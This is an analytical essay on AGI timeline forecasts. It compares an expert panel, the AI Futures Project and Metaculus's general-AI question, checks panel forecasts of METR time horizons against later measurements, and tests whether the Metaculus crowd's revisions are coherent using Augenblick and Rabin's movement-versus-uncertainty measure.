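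Comparing the other rows is harder because the event and the group both change. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose members wrote the AI 2027 scenario. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. This level of ability is more demanding than the panel's, since a system that beats the best experts at virtually everything should also beat a 90th-percentile professional on nine tasks in ten. A consistent forecaster would therefore give the panel's level at least as high a probability by any date, but the panel's median answers imply only about 20 percent by 2039.

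The difference in required ability alone would therefore have made the project's date later than the panel's. The panel also requires a commercial product, a limit on cost and a majority vote, which could add some years to its date. The project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, which brings its date forward. These conditions seem unlikely to explain why the project gives a chance of at least 35 percent before 2028 and the panel gives 20 percent by 2039, so most of the gap must come from different beliefs about AI.

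Some of the difference comes from timing, because the panel answered six months earlier. But in August 2026 the project's most bullish member already gave an even chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

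The project's range of 35 to 65 percent apparently covers its members' probabilities. If so, it measures only how much they disagree, and they share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when AI would replace the best human AI researchers. One extended the recent rate of progress, another extended what Anthropic had published about automating its own work, and a third kept only the runs of their earlier model that matched new data. The estimates ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, which looks like strong agreement.

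The biggest influence on the forecast was a single report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If that figure is too high, several of their estimates are too early for the same reason.

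The same update contains a rare test of an AI timeline's width. Less than three months earlier, the project's model had assigned less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with its most bullish member's settings. If METR's estimate is right, the August forecasts of the speed-up were too narrow.

### The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon

LEAP also forecast AI time horizons, which METR measures regularly, so its near-term forecasts can be checked within months. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates systems by the difficulty of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a human expert needs for each task. METR gives an AI system over a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the human time grows. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80 percent success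 rate. A three-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people three hours, though the AI may finish them much faster.

When the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80 percent horizon of any system was 1.5 hours. Panellists forecast the longest that any system would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The horizon would have to double about every seven months to reach the experts' median.

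On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80 percent time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within three weeks of the survey's opening, nearly all the progress that the median expert expected by December had already happened. Another 10 percent improvement would be enough to pass the median expert's forecast.

On 20 November, METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which describes capabilities that are also getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new results show recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, completing tasks that take a person about a working week, with task length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 80 percent horizon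 would have grown from 3.1 hours in May to about 10 hours by the date of the update, three times the median expert's forecast for the end of the year.

A working week is about 40 hours. Even if that figure refers to tasks that the models complete only half the time, the 80 percent horizon would have to be about one-twelfth as long for the experts' 3.4 hours to be right. The median expert also forecast that AI would first reach an 8-hour horizon at 80 percent success in 2030, and the median superforecaster forecast 2028. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI would have passed that mark in about October 2026.

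The horizons themselves are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human completion times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing the 10-hour estimate by 2.3 still gives more than 4 hours, so the 3.4-hour forecast would be too low even with an error of that size.

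The three groups' medians were all too low and within half an hour of one another, so the groups shared most of their error.

The same experts gave the 2050 date for AGI in the same three weeks. If they underestimated the pace of progress on software tasks, they may have underestimated it elsewhere. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job. The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and many of these consist largely of work that depends on judgement. According to Faisal, no model in the November update reached the required standard on that kind of work.

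## The Metaculus forecast for general AI, 2020 to December 2026

Metaculus opened its question about the first general AI system on 23 August 2020. The question lists four specific tests that a single system must pass, whereas the expert panel will decide by vote whether AGI has arrived.

### Four tests and three ways to settle them

| Test | What the system must do | What Metaculus leaves open |
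|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Pass as human for two hours of text, images and audio while judges try to unmask it | The pass mark and the number of judges |
| Model car | Assemble a 1:8 scale Ferrari from instructions written for people, using suitable robot hardware | Which other tasks count as "equivalent" |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90 percent on MMLU, the test of many subjects | Very little |
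| Programming | Solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer | Very little |

Metaculus requires a single "unified" system, not a bundle of specialised programs. For example, the system should be able to explain its reasoning on the knowledge test or report its progress while it builds the car. A language model that delegates the car assembly to a separate robot-control program might or might not qualify.

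The question can close in three ways. Someone may demonstrate a system that passes all four tests, or its developers may credibly state that it could. Failing that, a committee of the question's author and two AI experts he chooses can decide by majority vote. The answer is the date somebody first described the system in public. If a company announced a system in 2028 and the committee accepted it in 2031, the answer would be 2028.

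These rules can widen the curve even when forecasters agree about AI. Suppose 100 forecasters all expect a developer to claim success in about 2029 and a full demonstration to follow in about 2035, each with a standard deviation of 2 years. If they all think Metaculus would wait for the demonstration, the combined interquartile range is 2.7 years wide. If half of them think the claim would be enough, the range runs from 2029 to 2035. The extra three years come entirely from disagreement about how Metaculus would rule.

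The system must pass every test, so a forecaster's curve mostly depends on the test she expects it to pass last. AI systems that can prove long-open conjectures should soon pass the two benchmarks, if they haven't already. But somebody has to organise the Turing test and the car assembly, so much of the width of the published forecast may come from doubt about robots and about whether anyone will run those tests.

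A system may also pass the question's tests without being real AGI. In Manifold's play-money betting market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the probability that the system that settles the question would fall short of real AGI was 76 percent, though very few people had bet.

### Seven dated forecasts

The median has swung widely. Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023) plotted its history and found that it had drifted later throughout 2021 and then dropped steeply. It was 2040 at the end of October 2022, according to Hadshar, and about ten years away by March 2023.

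One commenter fitted a straight line to the medians, which had been falling by about 5.5 years per calendar year. If that trend continued, the median would match the current date on 9 October 2025, or on 31 October 2023 if the line was fitted only to forecasts from 2022 onwards. The median at the end of October 2025 was June 2033. A past trend in a forecast is a poor guide to its future, because forecasters who expect to raise their probabilities next year should raise them today.

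The next table shows the forecast from December 2024 onwards. The March 2026 figure comes from a stored copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*. The latest comes from Metaculus, which listed a central date in December 2026 but no quartiles. Two of the dates are approximate because Metaculus doesn't date its listings.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Median | Middle half | Width | Time until the median |
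|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,437 | January 2032 | July 2027 to April 2043 | 15.7 years | 7.0 years |
| February 2025 | 1,499 | April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 11.5 years | 5.1 years |
| October 2025 | about 1,800 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | 16.7 years | 7.6 years |
| March 2026 | about 1,800 | September 2032 | not shown | not shown | 6.5 years |
| Spring 2026 | about 1,900 | February 2033 | March 2029 to June 2041 | 12.2 years | 6.8 years |
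| Mid-2026 | about 1,900 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 | 8.5 years | 4.4 years |
| December 2026 | about 1,900 | April 2030 | not shown | not shown | 3.4 years |

The width of the forecast range rises and falls with the time until the median date. It was about 2.2 times as long as that time in the first three forecasts and about 1.8 to 2 times as long in 2026. Between October 2025 and mid-2026 the range narrowed by half, but the median date also got much closer to the present.

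In October 2025 the upper quartile on Metaculus was about 6.6 times as far away as the lower one, and in mid-2026 it was about 6 times as far. By this ratio, forecasters were nearly as unsure as before. The ratio can stay the same even when the range narrows. If a homeowner first expects her builder to finish in 2 to 12 weeks, and later in 1 to 6 weeks, her range has halved, but the latest date is still six times as far away as the earliest.

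### When a lower quartile passes

In February 2025, the forecast's lower quartile was 10 October 2026. That date has passed and the question is still open, which is unsurprising because the forecast implied a 75 percent chance of this outcome.

The miss should slightly shift a reader's trust between forecasters. Suppose a reader had trusted the crowd and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic had given general AI only a 5 percent chance of arriving by October 2026. The sceptic put the chance of no arrival at 95 percent and the crowd put it at 75 percent, so the reader should now favour the sceptic by about 56 to 44. If the crowd had instead put the chance of arrival at 90 percent, the odds would be more than nine to one in the sceptic's favour. The shift is provisional, because Metaculus could still accept a system described before that date.

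More forecast dates have passed on the related question about "weakly general" AI, which requires easier tests such as a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. The lower quartile on that question was September 2025 in the winter of 2024–25 and December 2025 by July 2025. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives an earlier median of January 2026, and *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* gives another of 14 April 2026. By mid-2026, all four dates had passed and the question was still open.

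These all reflect the same event not having happened, so they are not four separate failures. The delay may not reflect a lack of AI ability, since systems that prove new theorems can presumably pass a school exam. Perhaps nobody has run all the tests on a single system, or Metaculus has not accepted the results.

### What waiting does to the curve

A forecaster should change her curve even when nothing happens. After each month without general AI, she has to spread that month's probability over the remaining dates in proportion to the probability they already have.

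Suppose someone held the February 2025 forecast and then learned only that general AI hadn't arrived by 10 October 2026. The forecast put 75 percent of its probability after that date, so she rescales that 75 percent to 100 percent. Her new median is the old forecast's 62.5th percentile, about 2033. Her quartiles move from 2026 and 2038 to about 2029 and 2043, so the range between them grows from 11.5 to about 14 years.

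The crowd's median date for general AI was 15 April 2030 in December 2026, eleven days later than in February 2025. If the crowd's opinion had not changed over that period, the median would now be about 2033, so its forecast has in effect moved about three years earlier. This could be because people changed their minds or because different people now hold most of the weight.

Waiting can also narrow a range, depending on the shape of the curve. The next table shows three forecasters who all had a median of 2036 at the start of 2026, and what they should believe at the start of 2031 if general AI has not arrived. In the last row, the probability that it has not arrived after t years is 10/(10 + t), so the yearly chance of arrival shrinks over time.

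| Belief at the start of 2026 | Quartiles in 2026 | Width in 2026 | Quartiles in 2031 | Width in 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at any time in the next 20 years | 2031 and 2041 | 10 years | 2034 and 2042 | 7.5 years |
| The same 6.7 percent chance every year | 2030 and 2046 | 16 years | 2035 and 2051 | 16 years |
| A chance that shrinks every year | 2029 and 2056 | 27 years | 2036 and 2076 | 40 years |

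In the second row, the likely remaining wait stays the same however much time has passed. The forecast for weakly general AI followed roughly this pattern for almost three years. Its median date was 2.5 years away in July 2023, 1.8 years away in July 2025, 2.0 in October 2025 and about 2.2 in spring 2026.

A crowd's forecast curve adjusts for time passing without general AI only as people update their forecasts. Someone who made a forecast in early 2025 and never updated it may still have a quarter of their probability on dates that have passed. That probability fades from the published curve mainly as newer forecasts outweigh it.

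### Testing whether the forecast moves too much

Forecasts should move when news arrives, but a forecast that keeps swinging without becoming more certain looks suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this intuition into a test that doesn't require knowing what the news was. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, they define

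movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is 0.25 at a probability of 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. For a coherent forecaster, one who updates by the rules of probability, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In one of their examples, a person watches two coin tosses and gives the probability that both will land heads.

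| Tosses | How often | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then heads | 1 in 4 | 25, then 50, then 100 percent | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Heads, then tails | 1 in 4 | 25, then 50, then 0 percent | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 |
| Tails, then either | 1 in 2 | 25, then 0, then 0 percent | 0.0625 |

The average movement is 0.1875. Uncertainty starts at 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and always ends at zero. Movement therefore equals the reduction in uncertainty on average, although the two differ in every row.

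The equality holds because a coherent forecaster can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If her probability is p today and q tomorrow, q must average p, or she would already have changed her forecast. The average of (q − p)² is therefore the average of q² minus p², which is also the average fall from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q).

The test needs a fixed event, such as general AI arriving before 2030. Metaculus doesn't list that probability, but a straight line between the published quartiles gives a rough figure. For December 2026, the next table is based on the assumption that the curve rises as steeply below the median as it did in mid-2026.

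| Forecast made | Rough probability of general AI before 2030 | Squared change |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 39 percent | |
| February 2025 | 48 percent | 0.008 |
| October 2025 | 32 percent | 0.026 |
| Spring 2026 | 30 percent | 0.000 |
| Mid-2026 | 42 percent | 0.014 |
| December 2026 | 47 percent | 0.003 |

The total movement is about 0.051. The crowd revised its forecast repeatedly over these two years, but its uncertainty about whether general AI will arrive before 2030 rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.249.

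The excess movement is well within what chance could produce. A coherent forecaster who starts at 39 percent should expect a total movement of 0.238 by the time the answer is known, and the crowd's total so far is about a fifth of that. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for an event that starts at 50 percent, a coherent forecaster's total movement exceeds 2.69 at most 5 percent of the time, and their calculations suggest that the true 5 percent threshold is about 1.31. For their main test, which pools many questions, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, about 60 times the total in this series.

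A single series can't show that a forecast moved too little, either. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. Each day without one raises his chances slightly, so if he wins, the probability has crept up to 100 percent with almost no movement. The forecast for general AI before 2030 could creep down to zero in the same way if nothing happens. The passage of time alone should have cut the forecast from 48 percent in February 2025 to about 31 percent by October 2026.

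The median date is even harder to test than a probability. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of average dates could come from a coherent forecaster if the possible dates are spread widely enough. For such a forecaster, the expected squared movement of the mean date equals the expected fall in variance, but Metaculus publishes neither the mean nor the variance.

A changing crowd weakens the test further, because the equality applies to one person's beliefs. Suppose one group always gives general AI before 2030 a 30 percent chance and another always gives it 50 percent. If the groups take turns renewing their forecasts, recency weights could swing the published figure by nearly 20 points each time. Ten such swings would add up to a movement of almost 0.4 without anyone changing their mind. That is more than a coherent forecaster should expect over the whole life of any question.

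Real forecasters seem to move too much. Augenblick and Rabin analysed more than 3,000 people's forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found 20 percent more movement than their fall in uncertainty justified. People who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about as much as they should, once the researchers removed very rapid changes. A crowd can therefore be more coherent than its members. But the Betfair prices came from people who were betting throughout a match, whereas many Metaculus forecasts are months or years old.

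### The long right tail

The forecast has always stretched much further after the median than before it. In the five forecasts with quartiles, 68 to 72 percent of the width lay between the median and the upper quartile. So the width depends mostly on forecasters who expect a late date, or on the late part of each forecaster's curve.

The probability beyond 2199 was 2.7 percent in December 2024 and 1.7 percent in February 2025. Some forecasters may think that general AI is impossible, or that a catastrophe or a permanent ban will prevent it. Others may think that AI will become powerful but that nobody will ever test whether it can build a model Ferrari, as the question requires. The wide tails of the logistic curves that forecasters draw probably add a little to this probability.

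The tail makes a mean date almost meaningless. In December 2024 the median was 2032. If the 2.7 percent of probability beyond the scale were placed at 2200, the mean would be about 4.5 years later than if it were placed at the median. Placing it at 3000 would make the mean about 26 years later. If it included "never", the forecast would have no mean date. The median would be the same in all three cases.

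Manifold's copy of the Metaculus question displays an "expected" date, which was 2036 in one listing. That date differs from a Metaculus median by several years, but the gap may exist only because one is a mean and the other a median.

### Why the range halved in 2026

Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the interquartile range shrank from 16.7 to 8.5 years. The lower quartile moved only about seven months earlier, from October 2028 to March 2028, while the upper quartile moved almost nine years, from June 2045 to October 2036. At least four explanations could account for this loss of late dates.

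| Explanation | What would have happened | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| News | People saw evidence of faster progress and gave up their late dates | The same people's curves before and after each piece of news |
| New arrivals | People who expected earlier dates joined, and nobody else changed their mind | Newcomers' curves next to those of earlier forecasters |
| Renewed forecasts | People who already expected early dates re-entered them and gained weight | The number of nearly unchanged renewals, and the same curve with equal weights |
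| Reworded criteria | Metaculus made a test easier, and people adjusted their dates | The date of the edit, and any jump in the forecasts just after it |

Metaculus reworded the question at some point. The older text required at least 75 percent in every subject of the knowledge test and 90 percent on average, while the copy that Longterm Wiki stored on 15 March 2026 required only the average. An easier test can only make the forecast date earlier. But the median was still February 2033 in spring 2026, after the edit, and moved to November 2030 later. The rewording might explain some of the narrowing before spring, but it is unlikely to have caused the later changes.

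News seems to explain the later narrowing better. METR published its measurement of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, probably between the spring and mid-2026 listings. Over the same period, the range for weakly general AI narrowed from 5.3 to 3.1 years, as expected if people were reacting to the same events. By December, Metaculus also listed the AI Futures Project's November update among the factors that could hasten general AI. Forecasters who moved because of that update were adopting some of the project's view, so agreement between the two forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks.

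New forecasters could also explain this. The number of forecasters rose from about 1,800 to about 1,900. If the newest 100 forecasts all came from newcomers and nobody else had renewed theirs, the newcomers would have held about 70 percent of the weight. Something similar may have happened in spring 2022, when the median moved about six years earlier and the number of forecasters rose from 284 to 354 within a month. Under the current formula, those 70 newcomers could have held up to 87 percent of the weight.

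Related questions on Metaculus give further reason to suspect that the mix of forecasters affects the medians. In mid-2026, the medians for weakly general and general AI were 38 months apart. On a separate question, the median forecast for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Superintelligence should not arrive before general AI, so one would expect at least 38. Only 357 people had answered the separate question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI, so the two groups may have held different views.

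A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* pointed out that the mismatch doesn't prove anyone was inconsistent, because the gap between two medians need not equal the median gap. Suppose three people expect weakly general AI in 2027, 2027 and 2035, and general AI in 2028, 2036 and 2037, respectively. The medians, 2027 and 2036, are nine years apart, but their individual gaps are one, nine and two years, with a median of two.

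Metaculus keeps each person's past forecasts, so it could publish a curve for only the people who forecast both before October 2025 and after May 2026. This would separate the effect of news from the effect of new forecasters joining. The expert panel made a similar comparison when it repeated its question about the importance of AI.
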